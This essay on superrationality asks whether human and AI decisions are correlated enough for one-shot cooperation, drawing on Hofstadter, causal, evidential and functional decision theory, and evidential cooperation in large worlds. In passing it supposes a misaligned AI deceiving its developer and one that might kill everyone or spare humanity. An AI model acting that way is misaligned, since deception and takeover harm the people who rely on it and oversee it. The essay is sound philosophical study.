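# Are human and AI choices similar enough for superrational cooperation?

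## Superrationality and why it is applied to humans and AI

Superrationality is the idea that an agent should choose as if others who reason the same way will reach the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term in a June 1983 column in *Scientific American*, which he reprinted with a postscript in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He had people in mind, but later writers have extended the idea to copies of a computer program, to civilizations too far apart to communicate, and to artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose values differ from those their makers intended. Each extension needs a link between two choices even though neither chooser can influence the other. This link is much less obvious between a human and an AI than between two people who think alike, because a human and an AI may share little of what makes people decide alike.

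### The prisoner's dilemma

The problem behind superrationality is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such games at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners that gave them their name. In Hofstadter's version, two players each send in one word, "cooperate" or "defect", without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are in dollars, with player A's first.

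| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A more in either case, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The same dilemma arises with any payoffs where a lone defector does best, mutual cooperation comes next, then mutual defection, and a lone cooperator does worst.

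It matters that the players meet only once, because neither can punish a defection in a later round. In repeated play, the threat of punishment can give players an ordinary reason to cooperate.

### Hofstadter's argument and his letter

Hofstadter thought the standard analysis overlooked the fact that two rational players who go by reason alone will make the same choice. He compared them to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, yet if the girl correctly gets 39, she can be confident that the boy will too if he works it correctly. On this view, two ideally rational players cannot end up with 5 for one and 0 for the other, because either both cooperate or both defect. They do better by cooperating, since each then gets 3 instead of 1.

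The argument is meant to hold even if the other player's answer is already in a sealed envelope on the table. A player who switches from D to C changes only what she expects that answer to be. Hofstadter also required that the players rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on that, and so on. He called a group of such reasoners superrational.

Hofstadter's argument depends heavily on the comparison with arithmetic. A sum has an answer before anyone works it out, but people dispute whether reason fixes an answer to the one-shot dilemma, and two careful thinkers who disagree about that will not reach the same choice. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), mostly argues from similarity instead, which he considers more rigorous and easier to apply where no authority vouches for everyone's rationality. If two players decide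 in similar ways, one player's cooperation makes the other's more likely, by an amount that depends on how similar they are. This argument lacks the certainty of Hofstadter's, so the strength of the link has to be estimated.

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends. He sent each a letter asking them to phone in a single choice, C or D, on the day it arrived and without consulting anyone. That choice would count as the player's move against each of the nineteen others, at the payoffs above, and *Scientific American* would pay the winnings. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. The letter described the recipients as all about equally bright, but it did not explicitly tell them to decide by reason alone, and Hofstadter later wished it had.

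Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15.

In this group of twenty, 14 people defected and 6 cooperated, so 106 of the 190 possible pairs (56 percent) made the same choice. If each person had independently defected with a probability of 70 percent, pairs would have agreed about as often (58 percent). Any 14–6 split gives roughly these figures, so they don't show that the choices were unconnected, and shared pressures may well have produced the 70 percent defection rate. But the split rules out, for this group, anything close to the full agreement that Hofstadter's argument assumes, even though he had expected most of them to follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion. One married couple made different choices, with the wife defecting and the husband cooperating.

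The players' reasons further weaken the case for a link. Several of the six cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting. Charles Brenner did not want a magazine to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin. A convinced superrationalist in the group would have matched these three by luck. Among the defectors, Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, close to the actual six. He then treated that number as fixed and defected, having used his inclinations, but not his decision, as evidence about the others.

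Larger experiments could be read as showing that people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's. Oesterheld cites work by Shafir and Tversky in which 97 percent of choices were defections when players knew that the other had defected, and 84 percent when they knew that the other had cooperated. When they did not know, the figure fell to 63 percent. Someone who treats her own choice as evidence would defect less in that case, because the evidence is useful only while the other's choice is unknown. However, the usual explanation is that people are inconsistent, and Oesterheld himself leans toward the view that people have no strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life.

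### Playing against an exact copy

Whether the argument for superrational cooperation works depends on what makes a choice rational, which three theories define differently. The clearest test is a game in which a deterministic decision-maker plays against an exact copy of itself, in the same circumstances in another room.

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act only by what it causes. Let *q* be the probability that the copy cooperates. The player's choice cannot affect the copy's, so *q* is the same for both options. Cooperating is worth 3*q*. Defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is always more. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, accepts that defection is rational however alike the players are and however certain they are of deciding alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a psychological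 twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so. Two copies who follow CDT therefore both defect and get 1 each. Oesterheld points out that a CDT agent who heard about the game before being copied would want to bind itself to cooperate, since this would cause its future copies to cooperate as well. Once the copies exist, binding itself would no longer affect what they do.

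Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what one should expect, given that one performs it. It replaces the single *q* with two conditional probabilities, the probability that the copy cooperates if the player cooperates and the probability that it cooperates if the player defects. Against an exact copy, these are 1 and 0, so cooperating is worth 3, defecting is worth 1, and the EDT agent cooperates. EDT can also favor cooperating with an inexact copy. As the other player becomes less similar, the two probabilities get closer, and at some point, which depends on the payoffs, defecting is worth more again.

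Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in a paper of the same name. FDT tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, an FDT agent reasons that the copy is following the same reasoning, so both will cooperate or both will defect. Mutual cooperation is better, so the agent cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such agents to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even though their designs may differ.

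EDT and FDT thus agree about the copy but disagree about correlations that involve no shared computation. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the older literature, a lesion gives people a love of smoking and also causes cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Standard EDT advises against smoking because choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the lesion. FDT permits it because the lesion is not computing anyone's decision. The difference could be large for a human and an AI. EDT counts any correlation between their choices that remains given what the chooser already knows, while FDT counts a correlation only to the extent that the two are running something like the same procedure.

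Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right. Lewis showed that the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave behind a visible thousand dollars. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 percent of professional philosophers favored also taking the thousand and about 20 percent favored leaving it. Anyone who firmly agrees with Lewis that the player should take the thousand has no reason to cooperate superrationally with any partner, human or AI. The case for superrationality with AI depends on giving at least some weight to EDT, FDT or a related theory.

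### Cooperation in a large universe

Oesterheld thinks that even if such a theory is right, superrationality adds little to dealings between people on Earth. People usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. They also meet repeatedly, so ordinary reciprocity works, and there are not very many of them. He instead applies the argument to a universe, or multiverse, so large that it holds vast numbers of agents who can never interact. This is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which means promoting the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that they promote yours.

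He gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering, in a world where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly further, a gain of 1 by her own values, or do something worth 100 to distant agents with other values, such as fostering a happy and inventive society. An agent elsewhere who prizes art faces the reverse choice, in a world full of art and of suffering that would be easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, her generosity is evidence that the other agent is generous too, and the agent she helps need not be the one who can help her.

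Even weak correlations between agents' choices can matter because there are so many agents. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability of cooperation by one percentage point for each of a billion others, it should expect ten million more cooperators. But an agent that pursues its own values also gets evidence that many like-minded agents do the same, so a large number of agents is not enough to favor cooperation. DiGiovanni (2025) raises a related concern in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubting that ECL should guide humans or early AIs because agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not.

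Unlike the game for dollars, ECL also requires participants to care about what happens in places they will never see or affect, because nobody in a distant galaxy can do anything for an agent who cares only about its own surroundings. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, uses the term "universe-wide values" for values on which a large enough effect beyond our reachable region would outweigh everything done within it. Many people hold such values only partly, if at all, and Finnveden notes that AIs might not hold them by default.

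### Three pairings

Superrational cooperation involving AI could be between two copies of one AI, between a human and an AI on Earth, or between a human and a misaligned AI far away. The possible reasons for a link between the two parties' choices differ greatly across these cases.

Two copies of one AI come closest to the thought experiment. They have the same parameters, so with identical inputs and no randomness they would give identical outputs. In practice, inputs vary and a language model usually samples its words with some randomness, so the outputs match less closely. Differences that do not affect the reasoning, such as the typeface of the letter, seem to leave the correlation strong, as Oesterheld says of human near-copies. It is often less clear that copies face a dilemma at all. Copies that want the same outcome have no conflict unless, say, each works for a different client or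 counts only its own score. Cooperation between copies is also poor evidence about cooperation with humans, because the copies are linked by parameters that a human does not share.

On Earth, the most likely links between a human's choices and an AI's are a shared origin, since the AI learned from text people wrote, and similar reasoning, if both work through the same argument. Lewis was willing to count a pattern of bits in a computer as a replica of a person, and he thought even a poor replica might have some predictive power. But he was imagining a replica of one particular person in a replica of that person's predicament. A developer deciding how to treat an AI has different options from an AI deciding whether to deceive its developer. The developer and the AI can also observe each other and reward or punish what they see, so Oesterheld's doubts about superrationality on Earth apply fully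 to them.

A human and a distant misaligned AI have no common history, so little could link their choices except similar reasoning about similar problems. Finnveden uses "misaligned" for an AI whose values are very different from what the evolved species that first created it intended, so an AI that faithfully serves an alien species does not count. In favor of cooperation, there may be a great many of these AIs, and neither side knows what the other has chosen. Finnveden still considers this link more speculative than one with distant evolved aliens, because AIs' minds and the decisions they face probably differ more from ours. He is unsure whether ECL gives humans any reason to benefit these systems, and would be surprised if it justified giving a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own.

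He thinks this reasoning could affect what both humans and AI do. Humans might build AI so that, if it turned out misaligned, it would at least pursue values that distant misaligned AIs approve of. If some distant agents care about the survival of civilizations like ours, a misaligned AI that accepted ECL might leave humanity a solar system to live in instead of killing everyone.

### Correlation and trade by prediction

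People easily confuse superrational cooperation with acausal trade, in which each side predicts the other and makes its own act conditional on the prediction. The FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) explains that a trader offers to do one thing if the other party does another, while an agent engaged in ECL observes that if it acts in a certain way, it learns that the other is more likely to act that way too.

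Two traders can be entirely unlike each other, but they need good models of each other, such as access to each other's source code. The difficulty is that trader A must work out what trader B will do, which depends on what B thinks A will do, and so on in a loop. Oesterheld cites a 2014 result by Barasz and colleagues showing that programs able to read each other's code can sometimes get out of this loop and cooperate.

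Cooperation through correlation requires the players to be similar and to have some uncertainty about each other's choices, because a player who reliably knows the other's choice learns almost nothing about it from her own. Acausal trade normally requires each party to predict the other. A very capable AI may be able to predict a person well, but the person can hardly predict the AI, so she cannot make her help depend on what it would do. Oesterheld therefore recommends superrational reasoning to humans and observes that discussions of acausal trade mostly concern superintelligent AIs.

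The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because two agents that each adopt a policy of mirroring the other have correlated their choices. Oesterheld also suggests that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade in which what the agents know implies the correlation without any mutual modelling. Still, evidence for one mechanism does little to support the other. An AI that helps a person because it predicts that she will return the favor would do so even if her reasoning had nothing in common with its own.

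## What it means for two choices to be correlated

Writers on superrationality usually call the link between two players' choices a correlation, a word that covers several relations that often occur together but can occur separately. Two players may tend to make the same choice. One player's choice may be evidence about the other's. Both choices may come from the same decision procedure, meaning how an agent gets from its situation, beliefs and values to a choice. Or two players who think quite differently may each work out the right answer. EDT and FDT give weight to different relations, so it matters which relations could hold between a human and an AI.

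### Four relations

Matching behavior is a property of a population, measured by counting how often the two members of a pair choose alike across many pairs of agents. Unconnected agents also agree part of the time. If one cooperates with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, they agree by chance with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Two strangers who each cooperate 90 percent of the time agree in 82 percent of games, so only agreement beyond that rate is a sign of a connection. Frequent mutual cooperation may involve no connection. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that staying silent becomes the dominant choice for a prisoner who cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. Two such prisoners would both stay silent, whatever they believed about correlation.

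Evidential correlation is the degree to which an agent's choice, given everything else it knows, changes the probability of another agent's choice. For players A and B, it is the difference

P(B cooperates | A cooperates, K) − P(B cooperates | A defects, K),

where K stands for the rest of what A knows. Against an exact copy the difference is 1, and against an unconnected stranger it is 0. Lewis used a closely related measure, the average of two degrees of belief: that a replica will decide as he does if he takes the thousand dollars, and that it will if he declines them. An average of ½ corresponds to a difference of 0, and an average of 1 to a difference of 1.

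Evidential correlation concerns what A should believe, and past frequencies can be a poor guide to it. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents made the same decision every time, the record would show no correlation, because neither choice varied. This would be true of two copies that had cooperated a thousand times in a row, yet a copy that is unsure what it will do next can still be certain that the other will do the same.

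Some philosophers think that a perfect link of this kind comes close to causation. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in the other half of the universe and describes himself as "quasi-causing" what the double does. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone in the right way here. He grants that this is not true causation but considers it just as good for getting things done. According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Huw Price went further and argued that anyone who thinks the contents of Newcomb's box depend evidentially on her choice must also think they depend on it causally. If Price were right, even a CDT agent would have a reason to cooperate with a copy. Lewis and Oesterheld both distinguish the two kinds of dependence.

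FDT relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two systems have it when they compute the same function, so their outputs agree for logical rather than causal reasons (Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus*). Two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 have it even if they work differently inside. If both happen to be pink, their colors match without this dependence, because one would still be pink if the other were green.

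The calculators also show how subjunctive dependence differs from evidential correlation. Someone who does not know the sum and reads 7336 on one display should expect 7336 on the other. Someone who has already done the sum gets almost no evidence about the second machine from the first, even though both machines still depend on the same function.

Agents can also arrive independently at the same correct answer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider two calculators on different sides of the universe, which probably agree because humans and aliens discovered arithmetic separately. They suggest that two species could likewise adopt the same theory of rational choice, and they count this as subjunctive dependence too. But this kind of agreement requires a right answer that both parties are good at finding, whereas copies agree even when they are wrong. Lewis observes that human partners, too, may be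 alike because both are rational or because both are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

The table below applies the four relations to the same pairs. The two people with a habit both grew up cooperating with strangers. The human and the AI each read Hofstadter's argument before choosing.

| | Matching behavior | Evidential correlation | Same procedure | Same correct answer, reached independently |
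|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copies** | Complete | Complete, while neither knows what it will choose | Yes | Not needed |
| **Calculators of different make** | Nearly complete | Nearly complete for someone who does not know the sum | Yes, both compute addition | Yes |
| **Two people with the same habit** | Often high | Little or none for someone who knows her own habit | No | No |
| **Human and AI with the same argument** | Varies with the AI | Strong only if both decide by weighing the argument | Disputed | Only if there is a correct answer and both can find it |

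### Common causes and screening off

The people with the same habit often make the same choice, yet each learns little about the other's choice from their own. To see how, suppose A and B are sisters who grew up in the same household. Half of all households raise generous children, who cooperate 90 percent of the time, and half raise wary children, who cooperate 10 percent of the time. The sisters' upbringing is a common cause of their choices, and nothing else connects those choices.

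| | Both cooperate | Only A cooperates | Only B cooperates | Both defect | Chance that B cooperates if A cooperates | Chance that B cooperates if A defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All pairs** | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% | 82% | 18% |
| **Generous pairs** | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| **Wary pairs** | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 10% | 10% |

Across all pairs, the sisters make the same choice 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An outsider who saw A cooperate should raise her estimate that B cooperates from 50 to 82 percent. But A knows her own inclination. If she is generous, B cooperates with 90 percent probability whatever A does. A's inclination therefore screens off the two choices from each other, which means that once it is known, neither choice is evidence about the other. Generous pairs still match 82 percent of the time, but so would any two strangers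 who each cooperated 90 percent of the time. In Hofstadter's experiment, Scott Buresh treated his own inclination this way.

Two players' choices can remain correlated even when their inclinations are known. Suppose the generous sisters sometimes defect because of an argument that both have read and tend to judge alike. They might then both cooperate in 86 percent of games and both defect in 6 percent, with only A cooperating in 4 percent and only B in 4 percent. Each sister still cooperates 90 percent of the time, but the chance that B cooperates is now about 96 percent if A does and 40 percent if A defects. A's choice is evidence about B's even though A already knows that she herself is generous, because it also indicates how her sister is likely to judge the argument.

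The table of sisters also describes two people who independently look for the right answer. The generous and wary households become cases where cooperation is correct and cases where defection is correct, and each person is right 90 percent of the time. A person who already knew the right answer would learn nothing about the other person from her own choice. But if she is still working it out, she doesn't know which kind of case she is in, so her conclusion is evidence about the other person's, and the figures for all pairs apply to her. If each person is right with probability *p*, their errors are independent, and both answers seem equally likely at the start, the evidential correlation is (2*p* − 1)². This is 0.64 when each is right 90 percent of the time, 0.16 at 70 percent and 0.04 at 60 percent. So even if the one-shot dilemma has a correct answer, the choices of a human and an AI that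 are only fairly good at finding it would provide little evidence about each other, unless the two also tended to make the same mistakes.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defense

Critics often accuse EDT of mistaking a correlation produced by a common cause for a reason to act. Their usual example is the smoking lesion, which causes both a love of smoking and cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99 percent of people with the lesion get cancer and 1 percent of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent will therefore refrain if smoking would raise her estimated probability of cancer by more than 0.1 percentage points, which takes only a slightly larger increase in her confidence that she has the lesion. Refraining does nothing to prevent cancer, so the critics conclude that she gives up the $1,000 for nothing.

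Ellery Eells answered with what philosophers call the tickle defense. The lesion presumably affects people's choices by giving them a craving, or tickle, which they can feel before they decide. The craving is evidence that the agent has the lesion. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, just as cooperating gives A no further evidence about her sister once A knows that she herself is generous. An EDT agent who understands this will therefore smoke.

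Oesterheld makes a similar case with a gene that leads people to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 percent among carriers and from 11 to 8 percent among everyone else, but people have only just learned this from a study. If an EDT agent reads the study and decides not to chew, her reading and her decision theory already explain the decision, so it need not be evidence about her genes. Similarly, someone who knows that a sprinkler has watered the lawn learns nothing about rain from the wet grass.

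The tickle defense assumes that the lesion works only through the agent's desires and beliefs, and that she knows what these are. It would fail for a lesion that changed how people weigh arguments, making them more likely to conclude that they should smoke. Even if the agent felt no craving, reaching that conclusion would still be evidence about her health.

Superrationality relies on this kind of exception. Two copies share their way of reasoning as well as their inclinations, so a player who knows her inclinations but not yet her conclusion can still learn about her copy from the conclusion she reaches. If she could foresee that conclusion, reaching it would give her no new evidence, and she would have no evidential reason to cooperate even with a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares note a similar result for Eells's defense, which yields a version of EDT that recommends smoking but also taking both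 boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) defends EDT and examines several supposedly realistic cases where it appears to give bad advice. According to Schwarz's summary, Ahmed rejects most of them and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems. EDT agents cooperate in these and CDT agents defect, and neither answer is obviously wrong. This fits the reasoning above, since people can often notice a craving before they act on it but see the result of a shared way of thinking only when they have finished thinking.

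Oesterheld also replies more directly to the critics, arguing that superrationality does not involve a common cause. A gene causes a decision, whereas similar decision procedures are linked by logic, so if one instance of a procedure cooperates, every other instance does too. Real cases are less clear-cut, because something must have made the two agents similar. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that any two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to many of the same historical events, and an AI's training on human writing is also a common cause. If the common cause gave a human and an AI the same inclination, each may be able to notice it before choosing, in which case their own choice adds little evidence about the other's. Their choices can still be informative if it gave them the same way of reasoning.

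### Reasons and who shares them

A link through reasoning extends only to agents who act on the same reasons. In Oesterheld's example, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. When Bob later hurts his left arm, people who saw Anna expect him to bandage that arm, rather than his healthy right arm or Anna. They can tell from her case alone what the bandage was for, and they expect the same act wherever the same reason applies. Oesterheld's general rule is that acting only for a particular reason is no evidence about what agents who don't know or care about that reason will do. So if someone cooperates for superrational reasons, that choice is no evidence about whether 19 opponents who all make fun of superrationality will cooperate.

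Suppose a person and an AI have both read Hofstadter's argument for cooperating, and the person cooperates because it persuades her. If the AI always cooperates in such games because its developers trained it to be agreeable, her decision is no evidence about its choice, even though the two match. If the AI is repeating the answer it saw most often in its training text, her decision is evidence about its choice only to the extent that the same writing shaped her own verdict. Her decision is strong evidence only if the AI's choice depends on how convincing it finds the argument and it judges arguments much as she does. Someone who saw only that both had cooperated could not tell which case applied.

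Oesterheld's section "Your back is not mine" describes a player named Dennis who tries to use such a link to exploit the others. Dennis reasons that if all rational players follow the same policy, he should settle on "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", so that everyone else benefits him without him having to cooperate in return. But he exempts himself only because he wants a higher payoff for Dennis, and the other players don't share that reason. A player named Dana who reasoned like him would exempt people named Dana. Exempting himself therefore gives Dennis evidence that the others are exempting themselves too, and that everyone will defect.

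A person would make Dennis's mistake if she concluded that AIs ought to cooperate with humans but humans need not cooperate in return. If an AI reasons as she does, it will more likely conclude that humans ought to cooperate and AIs need not.

Oesterheld doubts that any simple principle will determine which decisions are correlated. He compares the problem to applying Kant's categorical imperative, which requires a person to identify the maxim, or rule, she is acting on. Nobody seems to know precisely how to do that, and there may be no single correct maxim. He thinks correlations probably do have correct values, which would follow from a complete account of how to form beliefs and make decisions, but nobody has one yet.

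### Which procedure does a system run?

FDT asks whether two systems run the same procedure, but the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no objective fact settles this. He imagines a foreign calculator identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of every answer, so the two run different algorithms. If people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign, the two run the same algorithm. Nothing inside the machines determines which interpretation is correct. MacAskill thinks the same is true when a predictor simulates a person, so what an FDT agent should do depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the simulation's symbols.

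He adds that most accounts of computation make the problem worse. On these accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects the states of the two, and there can be many such mappings. Part of the US economy might map onto an agent's algorithm. An FDT agent would then have to suppose, absurdly, that the economy would be different if she chose differently.

Abram Demski, who defends theories of this type, replied in the comments on the essay. He agrees that a satisfactory account must rule out cases like the economy and that this is one of the main obstacles. But he thinks philosophers need facts about computation anyway, because anyone who regards the mind as a computation must say which computations an organism is running before saying whether it is suffering. He also suggests that dependence between procedures could be subjective, as probabilities are for Bayesians.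 An agent would then need a reasonable view of what depends on her decision, and there would be no further fact to discover. He admits this would add to the indeterminacy that Bayesians already accept.

Another commenter replies that the two machines in the calculator example are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns each one's outputs into the other's, and that the decision problem determines which translation matters. If a person's simulation answers in French, its "une boite" corresponds to her "one-box", and the difference in language doesn't affect the money. This is convincing for a simulation, because the predictor fills the box according to what the simulation's answer means. It helps less with a human and an AI that nobody built to imitate each other, because no predictor determines which of their outputs count as the same.

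EDT agents can avoid this dispute. Someone who knows how the foreign calculator's display relates to an ordinary one's can work out either machine's answer from the other's, whatever algorithm the foreign calculator runs. Similarly, an EDT agent needs to know how strongly her choice indicates an AI's, but not whether they run the same procedure.

MacAskill also considers predictors that do not simulate anyone, which are closer to the relation between a human and an AI. One predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor runs nothing like the player's algorithm, so on the natural reading an FDT agent treats the link as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Demski is not sure that taking one box would be right here, but he thinks the link could contain some real dependence. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children,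 and it partly explains a Scottish player's choice. If that player had reasoned differently, those Scots might have too, while the other nine tenths would have chosen as before. A language model that learned from the same books as its users might depend on part of their reasoning in a similar way.

If dependence can be partial, FDT needs some way to measure it. MacAskill objects that if a lesion were changed into a predictor in tiny steps, FDT would abruptly reverse its advice at some step. Demski answers that every decision theory reverses its advice abruptly when one option's expected value overtakes another's. This is a good answer if dependence grows gradually until it crosses a threshold, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens dependence without eliminating it. But they have no satisfying account of how an agent should reason about partial dependence in practice.

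One difficulty with FDT is that it asks an agent to suppose something impossible. A function that outputs "cooperate" for a given input does so by logical necessity, yet the agent must consider what would happen if it output "defect". Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so under the usual rules of logic the agent could conclude both that Newcomb's box would be empty and that it would hold a million dollars. He would prefer that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who defects, which is possible because some agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is fair as long as the agent does not know what she will choose, but it makes FDT look more like EDT, because she is then treating her choice as evidence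 about a logical fact. Demski reported in 2019 that the best available method for reasoning under uncertainty about logical facts had so far produced something closer in spirit to EDT.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that a procedure had answered one problem differently should hold its answers to other problems fixed. The question does not arise for copies in identical rooms, because they face the same problem, but a developer and an AI usually face different ones. Even if both ran the same procedure, FDT would connect their choices only if changing its answer to one problem changed its answer to the other, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for when it would.

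## How much correlation cooperation requires

EDT recommends cooperating with an exact copy and defecting against an unconnected stranger. A human and an AI fall somewhere between these cases, so whether EDT recommends cooperation depends on how strongly their choices are correlated. For one human and one AI, the correlation usually has to be substantial. In a universe with vast numbers of agents, a tiny correlation can be enough, but cooperation then depends on how an agent's correlation with agents who hold other values compares with its correlation with those who share its own.

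### Two players

Suppose A plays Hofstadter's game against B, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With probability *c* (the copying probability), B's choice matches A's because of a link between them. Otherwise, B chooses independently and cooperates with probability *r*. B therefore cooperates with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*r* if A cooperates and (1 − *c*)*r* if A defects. The difference is *c*, so in this model the copying probability equals the evidential correlation.

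If B copies A, cooperating gets A 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. If B chooses independently, cooperating costs A 2 when B cooperates (3 instead of 5) and 1 when B defects (0 instead of 1), for an average cost of 1 + *r*. EDT favors cooperating when the expected gain is larger:

2c > (1 − c)(1 + r), or equivalently c > (1 + r)/(3 + r).

*Appendix: What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, a companion to an essay on superrational cooperation in the one-shot dilemma, gives the same formula. *c* must exceed 1/3 if an independent B would always defect, 3/7 if B would cooperate half the time, and 1/2 if B would always cooperate. If B would cooperate 30 percent of the time, as Hofstadter's friends did, *c* must exceed 0.39.

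A gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so A needs a stronger correlation when B is more generous. If developers have trained an AI to cooperate by default, *r* is close to 1, and a person who cares only about her own payoff needs a correlation of nearly one half for cooperating with it to be the better choice under EDT.

Independent reasoning is unlikely to produce enough correlation to meet these thresholds. If a human and an AI are alike only in that each finds the right answer with probability *p*, then *c* is (2*p* − 1)² and *r* is 1/2, so cooperation requires each to be right at least 83 percent of the time.

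A value such as *c* = 0.4 can mean either that A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the AI reasons exactly as she does, or that she is sure it reasons partly as she does. The *Appendix* treats the correlation as all-or-nothing but notes that the mathematics is the same either way. An FDT agent could also use the formula, provided that *c* includes only the chance that the agent and the AI are running the same procedure.

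The value of *r* does not always matter. If a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, A gains 1 by defecting whatever B does, and the threshold is 1/3 for every *r*. The payoffs are then additive, meaning that each player's choice adds a fixed amount to each total whatever the other does. Cooperating lowers A's total by 1 and raises B's by 3. More generally, if cooperating lowers a player's own total by *k* and raises the other's by *g*, it has the higher expected payoff when *c* exceeds *k*/*g*. The *Appendix* gives an informal proof that *r* doesn't affect the threshold in any additive game. These games are much easier to reason about, because a person may have little idea how an AI would choose if its reasoning had nothing to do with hers.

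A human and an AI may also have different amounts at stake. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* sets a separate condition for each party, so both must expect to benefit. Suppose a developer can give up 1 to provide an AI with 10, the AI can give up 1 to provide the developer with 2, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the other. The AI expects to gain 3 for the 1 it gives up, but the developer expects to gain only 0.6 for the 1 she gives up. The developer should decline, and an AI that can work this out should not expect her to cooperate.

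### Why tiny correlations can be enough

With more players, each player's choice is evidence about the choices of many others. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. They value their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations hardly at all.

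Someone who chooses the shared good gives up 1,000 units of value and gets 1 back, a net loss of 999. She gets 1 more for every other person who chooses it. With only one other person, she would lose value even if their choices were perfectly correlated. With 999,999 others who each copy her with probability *c*, her expected gain from their choices is 999,999*c*, so she should choose the shared good if *c* is more than about 0.001.

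This example is unusually favorable to cooperation, because nobody minds when other people give up their simulations. In ECL, the chooser's generosity is also evidence that agents who share her values will do less to promote them, which is bad by her own values.

Suppose that *N* other agents share her values and *M* agents have different ones. Each can give up *k* by its own values to provide *g* by the other side's. Agents who share her values copy her with probability *c_s*, the same-values correlation, and the rest copy her with probability *c_o*, the cross-values correlation. If she gives, the expected change by her values is

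c_o × M × g − c_s × N × k − k.

The final *k* is her own sacrifice, which is negligible if her choice is evidence about enough other agents. Giving then pays when

(c_o × M)/(c_s × N) > k/g.

Suppose the two groups are equally large, each gift gives the recipient five times what the giver loses, and *c_s* is 0.30. Then *c_o* must exceed 0.06. If the other group were ten times as large, *c_o* would have to exceed 0.006.

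The formula contains the ratio of the two correlations but not their overall level. In the table below, both correlations shrink while *c_o* stays at one third of *c_s*. Each group has a billion agents, and an agent who gives loses 1 and provides 5.

| *c_s* | *c_o* | Expected loss, including her own | Expected gain | Does giving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 300,000,001 | 500,000,000 | Yes |
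| 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30,001 | 50,000 | Yes |
| 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 31 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1.3 | 0.5 | No |

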